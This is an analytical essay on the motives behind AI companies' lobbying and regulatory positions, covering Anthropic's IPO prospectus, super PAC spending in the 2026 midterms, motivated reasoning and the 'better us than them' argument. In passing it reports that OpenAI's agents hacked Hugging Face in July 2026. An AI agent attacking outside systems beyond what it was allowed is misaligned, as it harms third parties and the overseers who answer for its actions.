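Anthropic also admitted that its business depends on having the best models and that their capabilities may advance faster than it can develop safety measures, which is close to what its critics say.

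These warnings are somewhat better evidence of belief than a speech, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But they can sue over a risk the company left out and hardly ever over one it exaggerated, so lawyers have a strong reason to include too much. Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of such listings, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down, with only brief mentions of extinction. They can both be right, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with the views of Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

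Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for including little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus for the public. The criticism is slightly unfair, because a prospectus is meant to inform investors, but that is also why a prospectus can't replace a transparency rule.

Anthropic also names the government as a source of risk in its prospectus. It discusses possible nationalisation and its dispute with the Defense Department, which began when it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. In August a federal court found that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September an appeals panel upheld the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could harm its reputation and drive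 away customers however it ended. Investors therefore bought the shares knowing that the company had already lost business because of its principles.

They also learned that Anthropic's plans depend on speed. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Amodei later asked Congress to restrict recursive self-improvement for every company, and Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had told investors it would not undertake pacing alone.

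### Whether only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

Some critics think the need for capital is enough to explain why these companies oppose binding rules. They argue that only giant technology companies and a few large investors can pay for frontier training, and that these funders will not spend billions on a model the developer might withhold for altruistic reasons when they can fund a less scrupulous rival. On this view, a developer that puts safety above profit must change or fall behind, whatever its founders intended. It will keep a trust or a safety policy only as long as these don't interfere with the business, and its policy staff will not propose rules that could seriously hurt it.

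This argument is about selection, so it doesn't require any investor to make a threat or any executive to be dishonest. The reversal of Altman's firing supports it, and so does Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. But it overstates the pressure from investors, because a developer has to offer them a good return, not the highest possible one. Anthropic held back its Mythos models for four months and refused to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, and investors still paid more for its shares than it had first asked.

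The companies' positions on particular laws are a bigger problem for the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both needed enormous amounts of outside capital in 2025, yet Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and opposed preemption while OpenAI did the reverse. Google and Meta could pay for much of their AI work from existing profits, which should have left them freer to accept SB 1047, but they fought it. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so outside shareholders could hardly have forced the company to oppose the bill.

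A defender of the argument could reply that Anthropic's support for SB 53 cost investors almost nothing, because the law largely required what the company already did. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) similarly notes that Anthropic endorsed a far weaker law than SB 1047, though its claim that the company had opposed SB 1047 leaves out the company's later letter to Newsom. The reply is fair for SB 53 but less convincing for the blocking power that Anthropic requested in June 2026, which could stop the company's most profitable product. However, investors may have expected Congress not to pass it.

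### Pressure from investors or managers' own preferences

An executive may write the same letter opposing a law whether they are acting under investor pressure or from conviction. Emails or board minutes could reveal the pressure if they showed that managers had wanted to support a bill and changed course after an investor objected. Such a record would make Amodei's story much stronger evidence. Without one, the best clue is timing. If investors are holding managers back, a company should become friendlier to regulation after it raises money and more cautious just before it seeks more.

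Anthropic's record in 2026 partly fits this pattern. The draft bill that leaked in October, weeks before the listing, had a weaker blocking power than the company's June proposal. On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei proposed stronger legislation and announced the six-week training delay. But safety advocates had attacked the draft in the meantime, and their criticism might explain the change just as well. The June proposal is also hard to reconcile with investor pressure, because Anthropic had confidentially filed for its listing at the start of that month.

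Karpf observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic had $131 billion in hand and did not urgently need the money from a listing, though its computing contracts would require much more later. Managers who choose to expand rapidly are partly responsible when investors then expect rapid growth. The founders also control most of the ordinary votes, so they will find it hard to blame shareholders for Anthropic's future positions on regulation.

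OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules in September while it was seeking up to $30 billion, so its need for capital did not prevent that request. Its postponed listing will be a better test of whether investors explain its position. If OpenAI backs away from the federal audit mandate as the listing approaches and returns to it afterwards, investors will be the likely reason. If it still opposes a government blocking power long after it has raised the money, the more natural conclusion is that its managers don't want one.

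## Adapting to governments, elections and public opinion

Managers may also change what they ask for to suit what the current government and public will reward. If so, companies' positions should change soon after a shift in government or public opinion, even if nobody has learned anything new about the technology. A company that responds to evidence should instead change its position after new capabilities or accidents, whoever is in office.

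The explanation is hard to disprove, because governments and voters often want different things and a company that pleases either one seems to confirm it. A fair test requires specifying which audience the company was trying to please.

### Altman's two Senate hearings

On 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could take licences away. He also wanted tests for dangerous capabilities and independent audits. On 8 May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

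Between the two hearings, Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. Over the same period, the technical evidence of danger grew stronger. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If Altman had followed only that evidence, he should have wanted more oversight in 2025 than in 2023.

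Competition could also explain the reversal. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which came close to the best American ones, on the day of Trump's inauguration, so the timing can't distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI had also resisted binding rules well before Trump's return, lobbying to weaken the EU AI Act and opposing SB 1047.

This explanation fits OpenAI's later behaviour less well. If the company were simply following public worry, it should have asked for licences again in September 2026, when a bill with a blocking power was before Congress. It asked for mandatory testing instead. Altman's request for licences in May 2023 risked little, because no licensing law was close to passing. OpenAI asked for less when it was more likely to get what it asked for, which looks more like making bold requests only when they carry little risk than like adapting to public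 opinion.

### Company proposals under Trump in 2025

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that the new administration moved to preempt state AI laws, as OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted. In December Trump signed an order that aimed to limit such laws.

The companies also courted President Trump. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft pledged money for Trump's White House ballroom. Meta hired a former Trump adviser as its president, and OpenAI hired another to lead its energy policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump.

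These gifts and appointments show that the companies wanted the administration's favour, but they wanted it for reasons besides safety law. OpenAI, for example, wanted help with permits and funding for its data centers. The companies' support for preemption also doesn't prove that they had changed their minds, because they had resisted strict rules under Biden too. A friendly government may have let them ask openly for what they already preferred.

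Anthropic adapted in some ways. Its suggestions for the administration's AI Action Plan covered national security testing, export controls, the security of AI laboratories and energy supply, according to *AI Action Plan*, an encyclopedia entry. These topics suited a government that wanted to beat China. But Anthropic opposed preemption, which put it in open conflict with the White House. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of fear-mongering in pursuit of regulatory capture. A year later *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman".

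This is the clearest case of a company taking a position that the current government punished. The position was safer with other audiences. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop preemption from the budget bill, and in a Pew survey that year, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A cynic could therefore describe Anthropic's position as a bet on voters instead of the president, though a risky one for a company that sold to federal agencies.

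### What changed first in 2026

The turn towards regulation in 2026 offers a better test, because many of the events have dates.

| 2026 | Technical evidence | Politics | Company positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Anthropic has its first Mythos models | In a poll, 69 percent say the government does too little to regulate AI | Anthropic asks mainly for transparency |
| May | — | Federal testers get early access to several developers' models | — |
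| June | — | Trump's order sets up a review before release | OpenAI argues against required approval; Anthropic asks for a blocking power |
| July | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face | — | Anthropic repeats its request |
| August | — | — | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| September | More incidents come to light | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; Trump calls the danger a hoax | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory rules |
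| November | — | Democrats win Congress | Amodei outlines five principles for legislation |

Anthropic called for stronger government powers in July 2026 than it had in February. In February, Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. It cited the 69 percent figure, added "We agree", and asked for transparency and for targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave the group another $20 million but wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to slow or block a deployment. It justified the change by citing the speed of AI progress and the software flaws that Mythos had found.

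The poll can't explain why Anthropic asked for more in June, because a large majority already wanted more regulation in February. The government had started moving towards testing, which may have made a stronger request seem more realistic. But the administration had shelved an earlier draft of its order after White House officials and industry raised concerns about innovation, according to the accounting firm EY. A government that hesitated over pre-release review was unlikely to reward a request for a blocking power, so the technical explanation fits Anthropic's June proposal better.

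OpenAI moved later, and its motives are harder to separate. OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda on 3 June that listed "democratization", "empowerment" and "universal prosperity" before new risks. The company moved towards stricter rules only after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Engineers can learn from an incident like that and voters can be frightened by it, so it fits both explanations. Neither Mythos nor the polls had persuaded OpenAI to ask for mandatory rules, but its own incident may have been more convincing evidence or a more damaging scandal.

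If OpenAI's motive was political, its likelier audience was voters and the next Congress, not the president. Trump was dismissing the danger as a hoax in the same month that OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules. The Associated Press, in a report for ABC News, also linked the companies' warnings to political goals before the midterm elections. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI cannot accurately say the same, because of its 2025 testimony.

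But voters were angry mainly about other things. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped the Democrats win Congress. A company that wanted to calm these voters should have offered concessions on electricity bills, land use or jobs. Tests for biological weapons are an odd thing to offer them instead, unless the companies wanted to move the debate to a subject they found more comfortable.

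The best evidence for a political motive at Anthropic is that Amodei published his five principles in November, less than four weeks after the Democrats' victory, and said no incident had prompted the training delay he announced with them. But he had already called for pacing in September, so the election may have affected the timing of his outline for Congress more than its content.

### Campaign money on both sides

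Companies can also try to change the political climate. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges and a position close to David Sacks's, according to Fortune (2025). Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. The table combines figures from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026), *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

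| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Large donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit; Amodei, $1 million |
| Raised by 30 June 2026 | $75.8 million (main super PAC) | Over $80 million (nonprofit) |
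| Spent on Alex Bores' primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Anthropic's second $20 million came after the June figure, so Public First Action had raised more than $100 million by late July. Anthropic specified that neither donation could be used to influence a candidate's election. But money for public education frees other donations for the three super PACs linked to the nonprofit, which makes the restriction weaker than it seems. Anthropic set up a separate committee that gives employees' voluntary contributions to candidates from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

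The most expensive fight was over Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act whom Leading the Future targeted when he ran for Congress. He lost the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The networks became more cautious after that. Sledge's analysis of federal filings in late October found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest sum spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counted cryptocurrency and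 AI money together and found that most of the money spent on competitive races had backed losing candidates.

Anthropic's donations broadly match its stated beliefs. OpenAI's case is more complicated because the money came from its president, not the company. On 1 June OpenAI said publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, had advised on creating Leading the Future. The network's aims were much closer to what OpenAI lobbied for in 2025, when it supported preemption, than to Altman's warnings.

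By September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules while its president, Greg Brockman, was still a major donor to a group that wanted light ones. At the end of the month Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million he and his wife had pledged, because it was "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Employees had put pressure on him, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). The donation had also become a poor investment. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reported that AI donors were holding back because their money might hurt the candidates who received it, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of Brockman's views on regulation.

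Even donations that continued are an imperfect guide to what donors believe. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. A group that wants goodwill in Congress may support a likely winner whatever his views on AI. Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, which suggests that it would rather replace legislators than change its position.

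### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 on controls, audits and board oversight, shows how companies behave when the government offers them something weaker than they asked for. The one-page document mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

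Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for mandatory rules earlier that month. Signing a voluntary accord did not contradict those calls, and refusing would have annoyed the president without producing a law. But the signatures were useful to opponents of legislation. Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Whether a company keeps asking for a law afterwards is a better test of its position than whether it signed, and Amodei asked for one again in November.

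### The case for attainable aims

A sincere company also has to consider which laws are likely to pass. Suppose a licensing law would do 100 units of good but has a 2 percent chance of passing, while a transparency law would do 20 units of good and has a 40 percent chance. Licensing is then worth 2 units on average and transparency 8, so a company that can campaign for only one should choose transparency. If an election raises the chance of licensing to 15 percent, licensing is worth 15 units and the company should switch. The election would then have changed the company's position without changing its aims or its beliefs about the dangers of AI.

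Most campaigners ask only for what they think can pass. Much of Anthropic's record fits this pattern, including its support for the modest SB 53 while the federal government was hostile to regulation. But a leading developer's requests affect the chance that stronger rules pass. If every company that fears a catastrophe asks only for what legislators already accept, legislators have less reason to accept more.

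The defence also can't excuse every change of position. A company that wants strict rules but can't get them has good reason to ask for milder ones, or to say nothing about the strict ones until conditions improve, but it has no reason to argue against the strict ones. Altman could have told the Senate in 2025 that licensing was still desirable but had no chance of passing. Instead he called prior approval disastrous, which made it harder for anyone, including OpenAI, to propose it later.

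## Motivated reasoning and the "better us than them" argument

Altman may have called prior approval disastrous because that suited Washington in 2025, but he may also have come to believe it through motivated reasoning. People who want something to be true look harder for evidence in its favour and judge the evidence against it more strictly, usually without noticing. Most people also want to feel that they have been fair, which limits what they can convince themselves of. The bias is therefore strongest where the evidence is mixed, as it is on whether the world is safer with one's own company at the frontier of AI.

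### An experiment with a lawsuit

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) tested how taking a side changes the way people read evidence. Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Participants negotiated in pairs over a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew they had the same information. Each then guessed the award made by a judge who had read the same file, and earned an extra dollar for coming within $5,000 of it.

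The pair had 30 minutes to settle. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, and delay cost both sides legal fees. If they failed to agree, the driver had to pay the judge's award of $30,560, and each side lost $2.50 in fees, so together they lost half of the $10 at stake.

Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the file. Others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the file and made their guesses. Both groups had the same reasons to bargain hard, so a difference in how often they settled would have to come from how they had read the evidence. The experiment confirmed that biased reading caused negotiations to fail. Autor notes that when participants learned their side no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for differences in their perceptions. Across the team's experiments with this case, plaintiffs' guesses of the award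 were almost twice as high as defendants'.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a follow-up with 98 business students in which half of the pairs were asked to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. In the other pairs, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 above the defendant's, and 35 percent failed to settle. Among those who had made the list, the difference was $4,676 and only 4 percent failed to settle. Telling people about the bias had not helped in earlier work. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

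Paying people to be accurate also doesn't remove the bias. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, participants who had acted as prosecutor or defence counsel still made biased predictions of a ruling after giving up the role, even with a substantial reward for being right. Experience may not help much either, since *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) found a similar bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

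The comparison with AI executives has limits. The experimenters assigned sides, whereas executives chose theirs, and many may have done so because of what they already believed. Ordinary motivated reasoning should also lead people who profit from AI to think it is safe. This happened to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Bengio (2026) admits to "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue his research. For years he treated catastrophic risk as a remote problem that others would solve.

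Executives who warn of extinction have not made that mistake, and some feared it before they ran companies. If they are biased, the bias more likely affects their views on what to do about the danger.

### The argument and its premises

The "better us than them" argument lets a worried executive build dangerous technology with a clear conscience. It has four steps:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever any one company does.
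2. The total risk is lower if a careful developer is at the front.
3. Staying at the front takes revenue and speed.
4. A rule that slows the careful developer can therefore raise the risk.

It also needs an unstated premise, that the company making the argument is the careful one.

Suppose the first powerful AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if a careful company builds it and a 30 percent chance if a careless one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 30 percent. If it takes part and has a 60 percent chance of being first, the risk falls to 18 percent. A law whose only effect was to cut that chance to 40 percent would raise the risk to 22 percent. But a law that reduced the risk at every company by 5 percentage points, without changing each company's chance of being first, would lower the overall risk from 18 to 13 percent, so the "better us than them" argument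 gives the careful company no reason to oppose it.

Taking part may also speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety work. In this example, the careful company does more harm than good if its presence adds more than 12 points to the risk at every company. If it is only slightly more careful than its rivals, with a risk of 25 percent against their 30, the threshold is 3 points. The conclusion depends on how much safer the company is and how much it speeds up the others, and its leaders are badly placed to judge either fairly.

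### Amodei's race to the top

The strongest version of the argument is Amodei's. In November 2026, he wrote that the "race to the top" meant showing that responsible practices were possible and using market pressure to spread them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. Rivals could adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques, and its detailed risk reports would help the public oversee the industry. In the worked example, this would lower the 30 percent risk at the other companies, which helps even if one of them is first.

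Amodei described how the pressure works in recruitment. When candidates join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that after a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He thought customers and the media sometimes had a similar effect.

He also acknowledged a "real tension". A leading company can pull its rivals up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he added that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. That weakens the second premise a little, because a careful developer could do some good without leading.

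Amodei has also used the simpler version, telling CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology, according to the Chinese news report *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The November essay played down this concern about who gets there first.

### Versions at other companies

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have a useful influence on AI's effects. It also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and help it instead, if that project came close to building general AI first. That promise allows that another developer might be the careful one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made the more technical argument that researchers need more powerful AI to make later systems safe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are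 "gambling with our lives"*. This could justify working on strong models, but it does not show that OpenAI has to build them. Pachocki also wanted binding rules that would slow everyone.

Hassabis of Google DeepMind accepted something like the first premise when he said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined it. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he announced xAI that July. He may have thought that a person who can't stop a race should join it, but he may just as easily have wanted to catch up.

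Bengio says all the American companies make the full argument, each claiming that it alone will deploy powerful AI morally. He is a critic and quotes no executive saying so. If he is right, at most one company's claim can be true, just as a plaintiff and a defendant can't both be right about the same award.

### What can be tested

The first premise is true in a narrow sense, because if Anthropic closed tomorrow, its competitors would carry on. But Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could still stop all of them. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, but his case rests on fairly concrete facts. A few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so governments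 could ban training above a certain size and monitor the places where it can happen.

This opportunity may not last. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years at the slowest of these rates, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest. A finished model can run on a few chips, and a government could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

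Barnett lists the influence of AI companies among the things that could leave governments unable to act. A company that believes AI is coming anyway, and therefore lobbies against laws that might prevent it, helps make its own belief true. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the belief in inevitable doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief in an inevitable race may also be false and self-fulfilling, though his calls for coordinated pacing since September 2026 show that he no longer treats the speed of the race as fixed.

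The second premise is harder to test, but researchers could try by recording when each company adopted a safety practice and whether recruits, customers, governments or a scandal had prompted it. Amodei offers his own experience instead of such a record. He also mentions one recent case, in which Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and the White House accord later that month advocated similar steps for the whole industry. But the accord was a deal with the president, so it provides little evidence about market pressure.

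A rival can also copy a practice in name only. Fortune (2024) reported that safety work helps companies recruit, but also that OpenAI presented its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, as vital and then never gave it the promised resources. The team lasted less than a year.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has also pushed its competitors to move faster. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said that Anthropic had largely provoked the latest race towards self-improving AI because its leaders thought that race was inevitable. In his account, reported by 凤凰网科技, OpenAI gave up projects such as its video generator Sora to keep up. Pachocki said that OpenAI pursued self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, which is consistent with Coxon's account, although Pachocki did not name Anthropic as the cause. The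 harm from a faster race could be larger than the benefit of any safety practice that OpenAI copied, but nobody has measured either.

On the third premise, staying at the frontier clearly takes a great deal of money, but the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that a company can slow down somewhat and still stay there. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 lasted two weeks, according to CTV News.

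### Coxon's resignation and Bengio's advice

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, most of it at OpenAI. In his resignation thread, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he thought, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

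He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He worried that pressure to race would lead it to compromise, and that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped justify pushing on. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also stressed that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure, not fake.

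Several people at Anthropic agreed with much of this and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

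They disagreed about what follows from the danger. Coxon thought that entering the final stage of the race required "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He thought coordination was a better one, because the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more feasible, and he thought Anthropic's leaders gave up on negotiation too easily. This is an objection to the first premise. He also objected on moral grounds that nobody should join such a race even if it is inevitable. This won't convince someone who judges actions only by their results, since staying out could make the outcome worse, but it is enough on its own for someone who thinks some gambles with other people's lives are wrong whatever the alternative.

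A month later, Bengio published an open letter to researchers at the frontier companies. He told those who truly prioritise safety that "it is time for you to leave". He granted that there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time, even with the companies asking them to.

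If the most worried researchers follow Bengio's advice and leave, the people who remain may be less careful, and the models they build may be less safe. Leaving could still reduce the risk if it slowed the companies or made warnings about AI harder for governments to ignore. Coxon's departure drew attention, since his first post had more than 115 million views within about a day. But one resignation does not slow a large company, and neither Coxon nor Bengio shows that enough people would follow.

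### Who joins and who leaves

Nearly all the staff at a frontier company could accept the "better us than them" argument without any of them reasoning badly. Suppose that 40 of 100 equally informed researchers think working at such a company lowers the risk of catastrophe, and the other 60 think it raises the risk. If 30 of the first group and 5 of the second take jobs there, 86 percent of the staff will accept the argument, compared with 40 percent of all 100 researchers. If three of the five doubters later resign, the share rises to 94 percent. This agreement results from who joined and who left, without anyone changing their mind, so it is poor evidence that the argument is right.

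Companies select their leaders in much the same way. A person who thought in 2021 that nobody should build frontier AI would not have founded Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and have presented their company as the safer one ever since. Such moves can also concentrate the most worried people at Anthropic, which may partly explain why Coxon found the two workplaces so different.

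Not everyone who leaves gives this reason. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a wave of departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in early 2026, including that of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but did not say exactly why he was leaving.

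If selection explains the agreement, employees accepted the argument before they joined, whereas if motivated reasoning explains it, many came to accept it afterwards and should find it more convincing as their shares and seniority grow. A survey of researchers before and after they take such jobs could distinguish the two explanations. Amodei's account is consistent with motivated reasoning. He writes that he entered the field in 2014 because of its promise for medicine, soon came to see that AI would also bring serious risks, and then faced the question of whether to work in the field at all. He was already working in it when he considered that question, much like the participants who learned their side before they read the file.

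### Why the charge is hard to settle

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks that good intentions like his are "easily warped in utterly predictable ways". He compares Anthropic with the effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with its money but ended up buying itself a castle.

A critic can fit almost any behaviour to the charge of motivated reasoning. The critic can say that Anthropic is rationalising when it resists a rule, and that when it makes a sacrifice, it does so to feel entitled to feel good about everything else. Executives can't clear themselves by looking inward, because people who know about the bias still think they are free of it. Babcock and colleagues could measure it only because they had assigned the sides at random and knew what the judge had awarded, and neither is possible for the companies that build AI.

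The charge of motivated reasoning also applies to the critics. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter asks researchers to join efforts like it. The Canadian and German governments had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. He describes LawZero as "running our own race" on a more certain path, which a person in his position would want to believe. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, so he has a reason to think he was right to leave. Concern for a reputation or a cause can bias people too, though these motives seem weaker than a stake in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

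Proof of bias would not make the argument false. Plaintiffs had a motive to guess high, but one who guessed $31,000 was still nearly right. Whether the argument is true depends on whether governments can stop the race and how much Anthropic changes its rivals' behaviour, and neither depends on what Amodei wants.

A more useful test is whether the argument ever leads a company to a conclusion it dislikes. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company's earlier promise to pause was a more definite version of this, made when it had much less to lose by stopping. Dropping the promise in February 2026 may have been right, but it removed the clearest rule that could have required Anthropic to stop against its own interest. However, in June Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block its models, which would give the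 decision to people who own none of its shares.

The "better us than them" argument explains less of the lobbying than its fame suggests. In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI appealed to federal authority and California's economy, and did not claim that slowing OpenAI would let a less careful company win. Executives may have privately believed this and opposed the bill partly because of it, but they gave other reasons in public.

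The only remedy that worked in the experiments was making people write down the weak points of their own case. One weak point in Anthropic's case, which Amodei admits, is that being ahead accelerates the field. He doesn't estimate the size of this effect, though it could determine whether Anthropic lowers or raises the risk.

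## The split between safety staff and government affairs staff

A company can end up with conflicting positions even when nobody in it engages in motivated reasoning, because the people who write the warnings and the people who deal with bills have different jobs.

### How a company comes to hold two positions

Suppose a legislator sends a company a draft law that requires outside audits. A lawyer proposes deleting the word "adequate" because it could lose the company a lawsuit. A product manager points out that an audit before release would delay a launch. A lobbyist, who wants to stay on good terms with the legislator, asks for a few exemptions but doesn't try to defeat the bill. A trade association then writes on behalf of all its members and takes a position that even the most reluctant will accept. If each of these four removes 15 percent of the bill's remaining protective value, only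 52 percent is left, although none of them intended to weaken it that much. The researchers who wrote the company's warnings about loss of control may never see the draft.

The two groups are also judged on different results. A safety researcher builds a reputation by finding dangers, while a lobbyist succeeds when a bill the company opposes fails or one it can tolerate passes. Managers reviewing the lobbyist's work cannot count the catastrophes that a stronger clause would have prevented.

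The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this kind of separation in 1977 and called it decoupling. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. When the structures conflict with the work, an organisation can keep both by loosening the link between them. It can do this without anyone lying, by leaving its goals vague, avoiding close inspection and trusting its professionals to act in good faith. Schools, for example, keep careful records of who is qualified to teach but seldom check what happens in the classroom.

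The idea fits AI companies only in part, because their safety staff do affect the product. Anthropic held back its Mythos models for four months, and a purely ceremonial safety policy would not have caused that delay. It is more plausible that the warnings influence the models but not the lobbying. If so, a company's lobbying should match its warnings more closely when the people responsible for the warnings take charge of the lobbying.

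### Who handles policy at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, worked in the Clinton White House and later for Airbnb. OpenAI's 2024 letter against SB 1047 came from Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer and former general counsel. Neither man is a safety researcher. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for enforceable safety standards. The global standards that the company proposed that month would not have been binding in themselves, but Lehane was also asking Congress for mandatory national rules. The two sides of the company therefore differed mainly on how binding an international standard should be.

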